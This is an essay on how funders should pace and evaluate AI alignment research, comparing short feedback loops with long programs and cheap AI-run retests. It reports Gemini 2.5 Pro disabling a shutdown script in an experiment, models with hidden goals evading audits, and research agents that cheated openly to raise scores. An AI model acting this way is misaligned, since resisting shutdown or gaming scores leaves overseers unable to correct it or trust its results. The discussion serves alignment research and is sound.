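Most of the earlier AI programs could be delayed without losing their value. Dropping neural networks in the 1960s slowed progress, but the idea still worked when others returned to it. Alignment research may have a deadline, because methods for detecting deception are of little use if they arrive after a dangerous model does. The program that is worth 5 without a test has an expected payoff of 20 and a remaining cost of 15. If it needs ten years and the funder thinks there is only a 50% chance of having that long, the expected payoff falls to 10, which is less than the remaining cost.

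The market also corrects mistakes less reliably in alignment research. Banks could count misread checks, and companies stopped buying expert systems that cost too much to maintain. Customers pay for AI models that make fewer errors, but they have no reason to complain about a model that successfully hides its aims. Alignment funders therefore have to create most of the feedback that earlier programs got from buyers.

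Success is hard to observe even for experts. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal, and an audit finds 60% of such goals and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to about 4%, which is useful but far from proof. Researchers would have to estimate the 60% by testing the audit on models they had deliberately trained to have hidden goals. The rate might be lower for a model that acquired its goal by accident and was better at concealing it.

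These differences do not all favor the same policy. A near deadline gives funders a reason to prefer quick results, but they also have reason to distrust those results because success is hard to observe. A method can do well on every available test and still miss the case that matters.

### Two weeks or several years

Google DeepMind recommends very short feedback loops for most interpretability research. Its team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction shows promise, and drops it if it doesn't. A researcher who wants more time should set a second limit in advance and extend only once. The team thinks this would be sensible even if AGI were 20 years away, since researchers easily fool themselves when nothing outside the project can prove them wrong.

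One of its own investigations shows the benefit of starting with the simplest method. In an experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion about whether finishing its math problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they changed the instructions to give shutdown priority, the model always allowed it, so they did not need to study its activations.

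The team can work this way partly because it chose a more modest goal. In a companion post, Google DeepMind says it wants enough evidence to tell whether a particular harmful action came from scheming or confusion. That is much easier than proving that a model would never scheme.

Short time limits would have stopped some good work, however. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic often begins with a loose question and finds tests useful mainly at the end. Its successful work on Claude's awareness of being tested began when researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Another project, which Lindsey supervised, began by asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. They turned the work into measurable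 tasks, such as resisting jailbreaks, only after that. DeepMind accepts that looser limits suit this team, which has good judgment and, unlike most grant recipients, gets to study new models before almost anyone else.

Resolution argues for longer-term research because it doubts that experiments on current models will give anyone confidence about a far more capable model before a company trains it. It plans several lines of theory and experiment, "all of which could fail", in the hope that one success would be enough. Five independent projects with a 10% chance of success each have a 41% chance of producing at least one success. If all five depend on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true, and each has an independent 20% chance of success when it is true, the chance of at least one success falls to 34%. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, so a funder who assessed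 them one at a time would not notice the difference.

DeepMind's argument is stronger for methods that people want to use on the next few models, because researchers can test them now. Resolution's argument is stronger where no present task resembles the real problem. Even then, funders can expect a long program to offer a testable prediction within a year. Supporters of sparse models, for example, could predict how far the extra computation these models need will fall, and a theorist could name a result that would show the theory to be wrong. If they can't offer any such prediction, the funder can't tell whether it has good reason to wait or is only continuing out of habit.

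### When AI could retest old ideas cheaply

Few researchers want to spend months on an idea that others have abandoned. Wen, Qiu and colleagues observe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment already has more promising directions than people to work on them. If AI agents run the experiments, though, it becomes practical for a funder to check old ideas again.

Whether to test a failed program again depends on the price of the test. In the earlier example, the program that failed its test has about a 6% chance of success. Suppose a second test is as accurate as the first and independent of it. The program would pass 24% of the time, and a pass would return its chance of success to 20% and make continuing worth 5 again. The second test is therefore worth 0.24 × 5, or about 1.2, so the funder should run it at a price of 0.2 but not at a price of 2.

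Costs are falling at least that fast for some kinds of work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents look for training methods that reduce ten measurable failures in small models, such as deception and flattery. Running the model cost about $4 an hour for each agent, not counting the chips for training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, and the humans closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents because they tried about 150 methods and kept the best, while the 28 humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

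*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts at designing experiments on eight AI research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best experts' results with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the average human cost. In both studies, people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answer. Models do worse when they have to make those choices themselves. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked to propose research matched human communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence that it cannot.

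Even when a score is clear, someone has to check how it was reached. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, describes agents that sometimes cheated openly to raise a score, and others that misunderstood what the score was for. Each run left a couple of hundred sets of code changes in dense jargon, which often misled people who read them. Checking the experiments may therefore cost a funder much more than the $4 an hour spent running them.

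The calculation above also assumed that the second test was independent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains why this may be false when AI does the research. Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so many studies can reach the same wrong conclusion even if no agent intends to mislead anyone. Ten tests by copies of one model may provide little more evidence than one. Using models from different companies and having people design some of the tests would both help somewhat.

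Some interpretability questions already suit this approach. For example, an agent could train new kinds of SAE and test them on the harmful requests that the old ones failed on, because those requests are already labeled and a linear probe provides the baseline. It could repeat the test whenever someone proposes a new design.
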